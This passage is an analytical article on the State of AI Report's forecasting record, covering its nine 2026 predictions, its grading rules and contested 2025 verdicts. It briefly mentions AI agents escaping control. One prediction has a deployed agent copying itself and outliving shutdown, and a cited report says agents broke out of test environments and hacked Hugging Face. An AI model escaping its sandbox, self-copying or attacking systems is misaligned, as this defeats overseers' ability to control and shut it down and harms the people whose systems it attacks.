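# The State of AI Report 2026's predictions for the next twelve months

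## The report, its nine predictions and its grading rules

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck that covers artificial intelligence research, business, politics and safety, and ends with predictions for the year ahead. Nathan Benaich, a venture investor who backs AI companies, has published it since 2018 and publicly grades the previous edition's predictions each time. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026. It has 244 slides, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), and makes nine new predictions, all of which were still open in early December 2026.

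### The publisher and his interests

Benaich is the founder and a general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm. He writes in *State of AI Report*, a reference page from July 2026, that the firm invests between $500,000 and $10 million in companies in the US and Europe. Its fields include business software, developer tools, biotech, security and defense. Ian Hogarth co-wrote the report until 2022. Benaich has been the sole author since 2023, and a team at Air Street helps produce it.

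The same page calls the report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but the author owns stakes in companies that the report covers. Benaich (2026), *State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the new edition, mentions investments in AI companies since 2013 and names five holdings as examples: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and the protein-design company Profluent. This is more detail than readers had a year earlier, when *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, noted that Benaich acknowledged "unspecified conflicts of interest".

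None of the five companies appears in the nine predictions, but Air Street invests in security companies, and two of the predictions concern cybersecurity. One is about a cyberattack led by AI and the other about cyberdefense products from AI labs. A more obvious problem is that Benaich, who gains when AI advances, decides whether forecasts of its advance came true.

### The nine predictions

Most of the predictions concern AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment method or a code editor. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has all of them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

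The public scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives the predictions in this order and with these categories:

1. Policy: Visa or Mastercard brings in a dispute rule that "assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents".
2. Research: an agent "halves its failure rate on new tasks" after a month of work for customers, with no upgrade to the model.
3. Industry: a US regulator or exchange attributes an abnormal move in a stock to "correlated orders from retail AI agents".
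4. Safety: a cyberattack led by AI steals "the complete weights of a closed frontier model" from a leading lab.
5. Policy: a US state passes a law under which businesses must accept "cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents".
6. Research: an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda "beats human-led model research on equal time and compute".
7. Safety: a deployed agent "copies itself outside its environment" and goes on operating after the shutdown of the original.
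8. Safety: US AI labs "officially launch frontier cyberdefense products" meant to help others against threats from frontier AI.
9. Research: "AGI 2027."

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and the list doesn't include one. The launch essay gives reasons for only three of the nine predictions (the second, sixth and eighth), in one sentence each.

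Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on whether anyone can grade the last prediction, sorted the predictions by how easily public documents would settle each one after a year. Lee rated four easy because an official announcement or a public record would be enough: the card rule, the stock move, the state law and the cyberdefense launch. Lee placed the theft of weights and the self-copying agent in the middle, since the outside world may learn of either only if someone discloses it. Lee rated the two research contests hard, because companies measure failure rates differently and nobody has said who decides that one research team "beat" another. Lee rated the AGI prediction ungradable.

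### How Benaich grades

*How Accurate Is the State of AI Report?* (2026), an accuracy audit on the report's website, contains the rules. Every prediction is supposed to include a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that readers can check it within about a year. Forecasters use the term resolution criteria for the conditions, evidence and deadline that determine whether a prediction counts as true or false. The next edition grades each prediction, with a one-line justification, as a hit if it came true, a miss if it did not, or a partial if it was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". For example, the event might have happened at the wrong size, the trend might have come through a different company, or the figure might have come close to the threshold without crossing it.

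Benaich also promises never to edit the wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict. The authors grade the predictions themselves. The audit concedes that this involves judgment and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

A compound prediction comes true only if two or more separate conditions are all met. Lee reports that, for the 2026 edition, the publisher will require all of them for a hit, not just the easiest. The grade for one 2025 prediction is consistent with that rule. It said that opposition to data centers would sweep the US and sway certain elections in 2026. The second half requires the opposition to have affected the elections, not merely to have coincided with them. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the opposition became a major campaign issue, but its effect on the November results was still unknown when the report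 came out, so the prediction was graded a partial.

A prediction that fails one of its conditions can't be graded a hit, but it can still get half credit. Most of the new predictions could be graded this way. The fourth, for example, requires an AI-led attack to steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. If thieves stole only some of the weights, Benaich could reasonably grade the prediction a partial.

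Older verdicts on the State of AI Report scorecard are looser than these rules. The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that small hybrid image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, with a tenth of the parameters. The best model at the time scored 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. The scorecard lists the prediction as a hit, citing a model that "almost matched" that accuracy, at 89.53%, with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many. Neither condition was met, so under the audit's present definition the prediction would be a partial at best. The 2023 report predicted an investigation into a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election. The scorecard lists that prediction as a partial with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time", although "not yet" has usually meant a miss.

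The report has also departed at least once from its promise about wording. A 2023 prediction now says that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of inference chips (chips for running trained models). According to a note beside it on the scorecard, the 2024 slides had broadened the phrase. The prediction was graded a hit partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips, so the added words mattered.

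The evidence on verdicts is better. *2025 state of ai report and predictions*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, went through the grades for the 2024 predictions when the 2025 edition was new. Its answers on humanoid robots, Apple's on-device AI, a research paper written by AI and video games match today's scorecard. Four verdicts are a small sample, but they appear not to have been changed since the review.

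### The record so far

Benaich has published 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. The strict hit rate is the share of graded predictions that were full hits. The half-credit rate also counts each partial hit as half a hit. The yearly counts below come from the State of AI Report audit, which gives only the half-credit rate for individual years, but the strict rates can be calculated from the counts.

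| Year of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
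| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Whether 2025 was the worst year on record depends on how much a partial counts. Only two of its ten predictions were hits, and that strict hit rate of 20% is well below any other year's. Counting each of the five partials as half a point raises the score to 4.5 out of ten, or 45%, which is slightly better than 2018.

The authors graded eight of the first 59 predictions as partial, about one in seven, and then five of the ten on the 2025 list. If the thirteen partials had been spread at random among the 69 predictions, the chance of five or more landing on the 2025 list would have been about one in sixty. The 2025 list had three misses, as did each of the previous three years' lists. Compared with 2023 and 2024, it had three more partials and three fewer hits.

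Stricter grading may explain some of that. Another one or two of the 2025 predictions would easily have counted as hits under the standard that passed the image-recognition prediction in 2022. Timing also explains some of it, because two of the five partials depended on an election or a court ruling that had not come by the publication date. The 2025 predictions may also have been more ambitious, and the LessWrong review called them "aggressive" when they were new. The grades alone are not enough to separate these causes, but Benaich will probably grade a good many of the new predictions as partials.

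The audit also breaks the first 59 verdicts down by topic. With half credit, industry predictions scored 75%, policy and safety 67% each, research 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38%. The new list has three research predictions, three on safety, two on policy and one on industry. It has none on the three weakest topics, whereas the 2025 list had three on geopolitics. The new mix looks more favorable, although the safety score rests on only three predictions. According to the audit, Benaich and colleagues were better at predicting technical progress and the conduct of AI developers over a single year than business deals and government decisions. Three of the new predictions depend on similar outside decisions: a rule from a card network, a finding from a regulator or exchange, and a vote in a state legislature.

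### What the format leaves out

Benaich attaches no probabilities to the predictions, so nobody can check his calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Readers can vote on the website for what they expect, but the votes record their expectations, not Benaich's.

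Because the 2025 list was published without probabilities, its two hits out of ten don't show how well Benaich judged the chances. Two hits would be exactly the expected number if he had privately given each prediction a 20% chance, but a bad failure if he had given each 70%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time always earns 0.25. With two hits in ten, a forecaster who said 20% throughout would score 0.16, and one who said 70% would score 0.41.

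The State of AI Report audit fairly points out that most of the predictions describe unusual events, and that a forecaster who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing". The hit rate therefore shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, but the argument doesn't supply another benchmark. A 48% strict hit rate would be impressive if each event had a one-in-ten chance and unremarkable if the events were likely anyway, and the list has always included both kinds. In 2023, for example, a prediction of limited progress on global AI governance counted as a hit.

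The deadline is also unclear. Benaich lists the new predictions under a heading that names 2027, but introduces them as predictions "for the next 12 months". Twelve months from publication end on 8 October 2027, almost twelve weeks before the end of the year. Read literally, the heading would also exclude anything that happens between publication and January 2027. The scorecard gives no date for assessing the predictions beyond "in 2027".

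In practice, the deadline is the publication of the next edition, and that date has varied. According to Benaich's archive, the second edition came out on 28 June 2019 and the third on 1 October 2020, so the 2019 predictions had fifteen months to come true. Every edition since 2021 has appeared between 8 and 12 October, and the next will probably appear in or near the same week. The evidence used for grading can end earlier. For one 2025 prediction, about the most-watched game on the streaming site Twitch, the viewing data end on 1 September 2026, while the grading of another takes into account a United Nations meeting on 23 September.

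A few weeks matter more than usual here because timing was the most common fault in the missed predictions, according to the audit. The State of AI Report 2018 predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The prediction was marked a miss in 2019 and remains one under the rules, although chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. Similarly, a theft of model weights in November 2027 would fall within the year in the heading, but Benaich would probably have graded the prediction by then.

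## The 2025 predictions graded as hits and misses

Benaich (2025) published ten predictions in *State of AI Report 2025* on 9 October 2025. A year later, Benaich graded two as hits and three as misses. The hits were about US labs releasing open models and a Chinese lab topping a leaderboard. The misses were about shopping by AI agents, an AI-generated video game, and countries declaring themselves neutral in the AI race.

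When the list was new, the LessWrong review *2025 state of ai report and predictions* estimated how likely each prediction was to come true and compared the answers of two AI models, GPT-5-Pro and Claude Sonnet.

| Prediction | Grade in 2026 | GPT-5-Pro | Claude Sonnet | LessWrong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative game on Twitch | Miss | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Agentic checkout | Miss | 18% | 8% | 25% |
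| Chinese lab on a leaderboard | Hit | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| AI neutrality | Miss | 25% | 20% | Similar on a strict reading, much higher on a loose one |
| Open models | Hit | 22% | 25% | 15% |

The reviewer also set up betting markets for the predictions on Manifold, to be settled by Benaich's own grades. Traders therefore had to guess both what would happen and how Benaich would interpret each prediction. His interpretation probably decided the outcome for the prediction on open models, but it made almost no difference for the one on Twitch.

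### A generative game on Twitch

Benaich predicted that "a real-time generative video game" would become "the year's most-watched title" on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. In such a game, an AI model generates the scenes as the player moves through them.

The State of AI Report scorecard lists Twitch's five most-watched games between 1 January and 1 September 2026: League of Legends, Counter-Strike, GTA V, Valorant and World of Warcraft. None is a real-time generative game, so the prediction was a clear miss. The figures stop four months before the end of the year, but to overtake League of Legends, a new game would have had to make up eight months of viewing in the remaining four.

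The 2024 list similarly predicted that a game built around generative AI would achieve "break-out status". Benaich graded that a miss too, commenting "Not yet". The 2025 wording replaced a vague phrase with a public ranking, which made the prediction much easier to grade but much less likely to come true. The LessWrong reviewer thought Benaich was "doubling down on the 2024 mistake". One reader commented that a generative game might lead Twitch for a week, and would have bet 95% on the prediction if the deadline had been 2030.

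In the State of AI Report audit, Benaich's team say they prefer predictions that are "wrong in an informative way". The prediction about generative games wasn't very informative, because the audience for these games could have grown a hundredfold during the year without any of them coming close to first place, and it would still have been graded a miss.

### Purchases that AI agents complete

Benaich predicted that a major retailer would report ">5% of online sales from agentic checkout", in which an AI agent completes a purchase for a shopper. The prediction also required spending on AI agent advertising to reach $5 billion.

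The means to do this already existed. According to State of AI Report's July 2026 essay *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. It let ChatGPT users in the US buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, and more than a million Shopify merchants were to follow. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also published an open standard so that other shops could accept orders from agents.

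A few months later, the software company Salesforce attributed $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in global online holiday sales to the influence of AI and agents. That is about 20%, four times the share in the prediction. However, Salesforce counted sales that AI influenced, whereas a sale counts as agentic checkout only if the agent places the order. Someone who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy and then orders them on a shop's website has not used agentic checkout. Salesforce's figure also covers the whole market, but the prediction required a figure from one retailer.

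No major retailer had published a figure for sales completed by AI agents when the essay came out. State of AI Report wrote in the essay that the prediction would count as a hit only if a retailer stated the share in its earnings, an investor letter or a holiday summary, and warned that retailers have "every incentive to blur that line" between sales that agents influence and sales they complete.

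Benaich kept to that test in October. The only figure in the State of AI Report verdict comes from the founder of a company called Instinct, who reported about $1 billion in annual transaction volume, not a share of any retailer's sales. Even if all of it had gone to one retailer, it would have exceeded 5% only if that retailer sold less than $20 billion a year online. Amazon and Walmart each sell far more than that.

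Lee considers this the most useful of the 2025 predictions because its 5% threshold made it possible to grade it as a miss. Agents did buy things during the year, so a prediction that "AI agents take off in online shopping" would have been easy to defend as a hit, with Salesforce's 20% as the evidence.

Lee also thinks the miss usefully showed that agent purchases had begun but were still small. That goes a little too far, because no retailer published its share, and the evidence that purchases were small comes from elsewhere, such as the Instinct figure. The highest share at any major retailer could have been 0.5% or 4%. The missing data also affects the grade, because a near miss can earn a partial and nobody could show that a retailer had come near 5%.

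The prediction was easy to grade because it set a specific number and, just as importantly, used the word "reports". If a retailer had passed 5% without reporting it, the prediction would still have failed. Without that word, Benaich would have had to estimate the private sales data of several large companies.

The advertising condition was much weaker. "AI agent advertising spend" could mean paying for a place in an agent's recommendations, which seems to be what Benaich had in mind, but it could also mean advertising AI agents to people. State of AI Report acknowledged that no public tracker of this spending existed and proposed to rely on credible outside estimates. The LessWrong reviewer put all advertising in America in 2025 at about $420 billion, so $5 billion would be a little over 1% of it. Because the retail figure was missing, the grade did not depend on the advertising condition.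 If a retailer had reported 6% of sales from agents, it would have, and readers could have argued about the grade at length.

### A Chinese lab at the top of a leaderboard

Benaich predicted that "a Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", and gave LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by which answers people prefer. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index.

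The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). That put it first on Arena's WebDev board. Benaich graded the prediction a hit, but noted on the State of AI Report scorecard that Kimi K3 had come first in only one kind of task, which did not amount to "overall or sustained model supremacy".

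The qualification is honest, but it describes almost exactly the kind of result Benaich's team had said would not be enough. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the grading, states: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The winning result had to cover broad capability, survive routine leaderboard updates, and be strong enough to change what practitioners thought. Kimi K3 has a good claim to meeting the last requirement, since Axios reported that it "dazzled developers" and "reset the AI race overnight". But a front-end coding leaderboard doesn't cover broad capability, and the verdict expressly disclaims a sustained lead.

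The original prediction contains none of these requirements. It names LMArena, a website that hosts several rankings, without specifying the overall one. The LessWrong reviewer noticed this in 2025. They would have "bet big" against a Chinese lab having the best model at any point in 2026, but still gave the prediction a 40% chance because a brief lead would be enough and other leaderboards might count.

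A 2024 prediction that Benaich also graded a hit had stricter wording. It said that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 model would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 then narrowly beat o1, scoring 79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics competition, 97.3% to 96.4% on a second set of mathematics problems, and 49.2% to 48.9% on a test of repairing software. The prediction named the model to beat and, unlike "a major leaderboard", required more than one test, so a win in web coding alone would not have counted.

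The hit is defensible because Benaich has promised to grade the published wording, and an outside reader had understood that wording the same way a year earlier. Still, anyone who relied on the essay would have expected a partial at most. Explanations that Benaich's team publish during the year are evidently not binding, and the same may be true of any essays they write about the new predictions.

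The choice of leaderboard matters because a wider comparison gives a different result. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In data from before Kimi K3, every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, observed that Kimi K3 made the American lead less clear. But a model can catch up in coding while remaining behind in other fields or overall.

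By October, Benaich was describing the frontier as "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google", with Anthropic first on the Intelligence Index and Google first on Arena's general ranking. In early December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, but the State of AI Report essay had already noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had all released models, most of them open-weight, that could compete with the best closed ones on broad tests. A Chinese lab had led an important coding board, and Chinese labs were close behind overall, but they had not taken the general lead that many readers would associate with "overtakes the frontier".

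### AI neutrality as a foreign policy

Benaich predicted that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine because "some nations cannot or fail to develop sovereign AI". A country has sovereign AI, in the usual sense, if it controls the models and computing power it depends on. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) put the prediction more casually: "We expect some nations to just tap out and declare neutrality." The prediction came from the 2025 edition's account of how much governments were spending to keep up.

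Neutrality could mean at least two things. The LessWrong reviewer thought odds of 20% to 25% were about right if a country had to give up on building its own AI and also stay neutral between the US and China. The reviewer considered the prediction much more likely if the country only had to give up on building its own AI and use someone else's model. Many countries already do that, usually without announcing a doctrine.

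Benaich read the prediction strictly. In the State of AI Report scorecard, he acknowledged that "neutral AI hubs attracted discussion", but found no country that had adopted a new doctrine because its sovereign AI efforts had failed. Switzerland shows why the cause matters. According to GESDA, a Geneva foundation that works on science and diplomacy, Swiss authorities see their traditional neutrality as essential for bridging Eastern and Western approaches to AI governance. This is recognizably a policy of neutrality applied to AI, but Swiss neutrality is centuries old, so failure to build a national AI industry can't have caused it.

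The broader evidence also supports grading this prediction a miss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI sovereignty had become central to new national laws and strategies, and that more than half of the new strategies came from developing countries. Benaich counts about $138 billion in pledges from selected sovereign AI programs, though some were still choosing suppliers. Many of these countries keep buying from the same foreign company, NVIDIA, so they may well fail to become independent. But they have responded by spending more, whereas the prediction was that some would give up.

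A US export directive in June 2026 gave them another reason to continue. It barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access was back. A declaration of neutrality would not have protected a country that relied on those models. Benaich concluded that Europe needs enough capability of its own to keep essential work running through such a cutoff.

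A partial grade would have been hard to justify, because governments were mostly moving in the other direction. But grading this prediction took more judgment than grading the Twitch one, since nobody publishes a ranking of foreign policy doctrines and governments rarely announce that they are adopting a policy because an earlier one failed.

### Open models and the US administration

The hit on open models is the most doubtful of the five verdicts. Benaich predicted that "a major AI lab leans back into open-sourcing frontier models", and would do so "to win over the current US administration". The State of AI Report scorecard cites three companies. Poolside, a US company that makes AI for programmers, released the weights of two models, Laguna M.1 and Laguna S 2.1. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reflection AI, a startup, committed to open weights. The scorecard adds that "major labs backed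 US open-weight advocacy", but doesn't name them.

These companies were at least moving in the predicted direction, but the prediction also specified who would move, from what starting point and why.

Poolside is hard to describe as a major lab. The LessWrong reviewer counted at most five labs as major and thought xAI was the only realistic candidate, since Meta was already releasing open models. That definition may be too narrow, but Benaich named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when he described the frontier in October 2026, and the scorecard cites no open model from any of them. NVIDIA is a better candidate because of its size and research, although it is mainly a chip company. The unnamed major labs supported a policy, which is different from releasing a model.

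"Leans back" implies that the lab had been open before and had become less so. Poolside's *Laguna a deeper dive* calls the small model Laguna XS.2 "our first open-weight release", so the company had no earlier openness to return to. It was becoming more open, though. Kant and Warner's *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* initially offered the larger M.1 without its weights, which Poolside released later. NVIDIA had published open Nemotron models for years, so Nemotron 3 Ultra continued an existing policy. Reflection had presented itself as America's open frontier lab when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, the month of the prediction. *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, a July 2026 State of AI Report essay by Benaich's team, cites that funding as a sign that the trend was visible before the team made the prediction.

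The same essay also required the models themselves to be at or near the frontier. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did not qualify, partly because they were "a tier below". Whether Laguna S 2.1 qualifies is debatable. Poolside (2026) called it the West's most capable open-weight model and reported that it matched or beat several larger models on coding tests, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is impressive for a model that can run on a single desktop machine. But Poolside built it for coding, and being the best open-weight model in the West is a lower standard than being near the frontier.

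The evidence for the motive is the weakest part. Poolside says on its website, "We believe the West needs strong open-weight models." This is a political reason, and it may satisfy the July essay's requirement of an explicit appeal to US competitiveness, access to policymakers or national strategy, but it doesn't show that Poolside was trying to please the Trump administration. The administration had endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan, so a lab could expect some goodwill for releasing one, but labs also release open models to attract developers and customers. NVIDIA has a further reason, since people who run open models need chips. The verdict cites no statement, meeting or document connecting any of the releases to a wish for the government's favor.

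Benaich treated the neutrality prediction quite differently. It required a neutral policy to result from the failure of sovereign AI, and Benaich enforced this condition. The prediction about releases also specified a motive, a wish to win over the administration, but Benaich seems to have inferred it from the political climate. A government's reasons are about as hard to prove as a company's, so Benaich should have applied the same standard to both predictions.

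The hit looks even more generous next to Benaich's grade for a 2024 prediction about Apple. He had predicted that Apple's research would speed up the use of AI on personal devices. That use did speed up, but Apple's research didn't drive it, and Benaich graded the prediction a miss. The State of AI Report audit describes it as the right trend with "the wrong protagonist". The prediction about open models also got the trend right and the protagonist wrong, so it deserved a partial at most.

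Benaich also has a financial interest in Poolside, the first company the verdict cites as evidence. Air Street Capital lists Poolside among the companies it has backed, but the verdict doesn't mention this. There is no sign that the investment influenced the grade, and NVIDIA's release could have served as evidence anyway. But readers should know when the person deciding whether a company counts as a "major AI lab" owns part of it.

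Changing this one grade to a partial would give 2025 one hit, six partials and three misses. The strict hit rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the half-credit rate from 45% to 40%. The half-credit rate would then be below 2018's 44%, making 2025 the worst year on record by either measure.

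## The 2025 predictions graded as partly right

Benaich graded the other five predictions from 2025 as partly right, worth half a point each. Each combined more than one condition, and by October 2026 at least one condition had come true and at least one other had not or was unconfirmed.

| Prediction | What had happened by 8 October 2026 | What had not happened, or nobody had shown |
|---|---|---|
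| Data centers | Opposition became a national campaign issue | An effect on the result of a 2026 midterm or governor's race |
| Executive order | Trump signed an order against state AI laws | A ban on those laws; a Supreme Court ruling against the order |
| Emergency debate | AI agents carried out cyberattacks; the UN Security Council discussed AI | An emergency session called because of an attack |
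| Scientific discovery | Developers of three AI systems reported discoveries | Broad agreement that any of the discoveries mattered |
| AI film | An AI short film won a public vote and drew a backlash | Praise from a wide audience |

### Data centers and the midterm elections

Benaich predicted that "datacenter NIMBYism" would take the US by storm and sway "certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". NIMBYism, from "not in my back yard", is opposition to projects near one's home.

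The first half came true. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports that 65% of American adults, including 52% of Republicans, opposed data centers in their communities in August 2026. Critics of data centers had already won primaries, and State of AI Report notes that candidates in Georgia's October debates for governor and attorney general faced scrutiny over their connections to data center projects.

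The second half could not be settled in time, because Americans voted on 3 November, almost four weeks after the 2026 edition came out. Benaich could have foreseen this a year earlier, since the election date was fixed and every edition since 2020 had come out in October. Unless he counted primaries, the prediction could not have been graded a hit in that edition. The same problem arose with the 2023 prediction about AI misuse in the 2024 US election, which he also graded a partial a few weeks before the vote. The scorecard already has an "open" label for predictions that nobody can grade yet, and Benaich should have used it here.

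The vote has since produced plenty of evidence, but the size of the Democratic win makes it hard to tell what any single issue did. Three days after the election, Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, counted 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats for the Democrats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Even Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, who thinks data centers mattered, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win anyway.

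The clearest results came from local ballot measures, where voters were deciding about construction rather than a candidate. They approved 40 of 41 measures that limited data centers, according to Talking Points Memo. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in Reason the day after the vote, counted two defeats. If ballot measures counted, the prediction would clearly have come true, but "midterm/gubernatorial elections" most naturally means contests for office.

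The exit polls give mixed evidence on whether data centers affected the election results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, so the issue doesn't seem to have changed many of their votes. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, though that is enough to decide a close race if those voters would otherwise have chosen differently.

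Campaign spending doesn't settle the question either. Candidates and their allies spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Yet Reason points out that Democrats who put data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. That fits Wisconsin, where David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship, came out for a moratorium only after his Republican opponent pressed him on it. Democrats in difficult races may also have used the message more often, in which case the ads could have helped even though the candidates did worse.

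Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) instead looks at who lost. By Newsweek's ratings, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favorable to AI, but Newsweek doesn't give the share for Republicans who kept their seats. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on its five-point scale and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when Republicans lost heavily, most of the losers would have been friendly to data centers whether or not anyone voted on the issue.

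The remaining evidence comes from individual races. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Republican Senator Graham after running ads against "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to outside companies and billionaires. Aronoff points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. The most direct testimony comes from Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner in Texas since 1986. He told the Associated Press that the promise to fight data centers was critical to winning. He also said that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water.

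Tucker's account plausibly explains how the issue could have changed votes. But it is the winning candidate's own account, and Texans also elected a Democratic governor and senator that night. Both had also campaigned on data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), so comparing the three races doesn't help isolate the issue's effect. Better evidence would be a study that compared vote shifts near proposed data centers with those in similar places without one, ideally in a close race.

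The prediction refers only to "certain" elections, so two close races would probably be enough. With so much advertising and so many contests, the issue probably did change a few results, but nobody has yet identified one convincingly. A partial is therefore still defensible in December 2026, and so is a hit. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, an essay from before the grading, would support a hit. Under its criteria, a campaign ad, a debate, a poll, a candidate's platform or a post-election analysis counted as evidence if it showed that an AI infrastructure project had "materially shaped" a race. Benaich was stricter in October and wanted to see an effect on the November results.

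He had not changed the grade by 22 November. However, the website lists the prediction first on its page of "calls we got right". It is the only one of the eleven predictions there graded as partly right, although the page includes the grade.

### The order against state AI laws

Benaich also predicted that Trump would sign an order "to ban state AI legislation that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS". This could mean that the Supreme Court would find either the order or the state legislation unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, written before the grading, makes clear that Benaich's team meant the order.

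Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, two months after the prediction. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the team deserves some credit for reasoning that the administration would try again without Congress.

The order doesn't ban state AI laws, but it directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over them. The grounds could include interfering with interstate commerce or conflicting with federal law. The essay calls this "preemption by lawsuit, not by decree". The scorecard also mentions pressure through federal funding. State laws on child safety, data center permits and government purchasing are exempt. All other state AI laws stay in force unless a court rules against them or the state changes them.

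The difference also makes the last condition harder to meet. If Trump had declared state AI laws void, states could have challenged the declaration itself, and the Supreme Court might eventually have struck it down. An order that sends government lawyers to court gives the justices much less to strike down. If one of the lawsuits failed, the state law would usually survive without a court finding the order unconstitutional.

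By October 2026, Benaich had found no matching Supreme Court ruling. The essay had said that if the lawsuits never reached the Court in time, "the miss is ours", but that injunctions from lower courts would be an argument for grading the prediction partly right. Benaich still graded it partly right, though his verdict cited only the order and its methods, not an injunction.

The grade is partly defensible under the general grading rules because the direction was right. Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order, well before the deadline. However, the prediction failed two conditions, and the ruling was its bolder part. The team also wrote in the essay that it had known from the start that "litigation clocks are unkind to twelve-month predictions."

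A miss would have been a better grade for this prediction. Unlike the election prediction, it names no date after October 2026, so there was no reason to wait for the courts. It did not come true in time, which Benaich's team have said should count against a forecast.

### An emergency debate on AI security

The third "partly right" grade is the hardest to defend. Benaich predicted that "a deepfake/agent-driven cyber attack" would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN.

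In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign run largely by AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was unclear whether any such attack would lead to an emergency debate.

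Benaich's team had set out their criteria in July, in State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* For a hit, a specific attack had to make the Security Council meet urgently or make NATO's members consult under Article 4 of their treaty, which any member can invoke when it feels threatened. The team expressly ruled out scheduled debates: "A calendared thematic debate does not clear the bar."

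The October verdict nevertheless relies on a Security Council meeting on 23 September, and what is known about that meeting suggests it was planned. France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and used it to convene a ministerial briefing, chaired by the French foreign minister, during the week world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) quotes a French diplomatic source who said on 14 September that the meeting should take place the following week, so France had it in mind at least nine days ahead.

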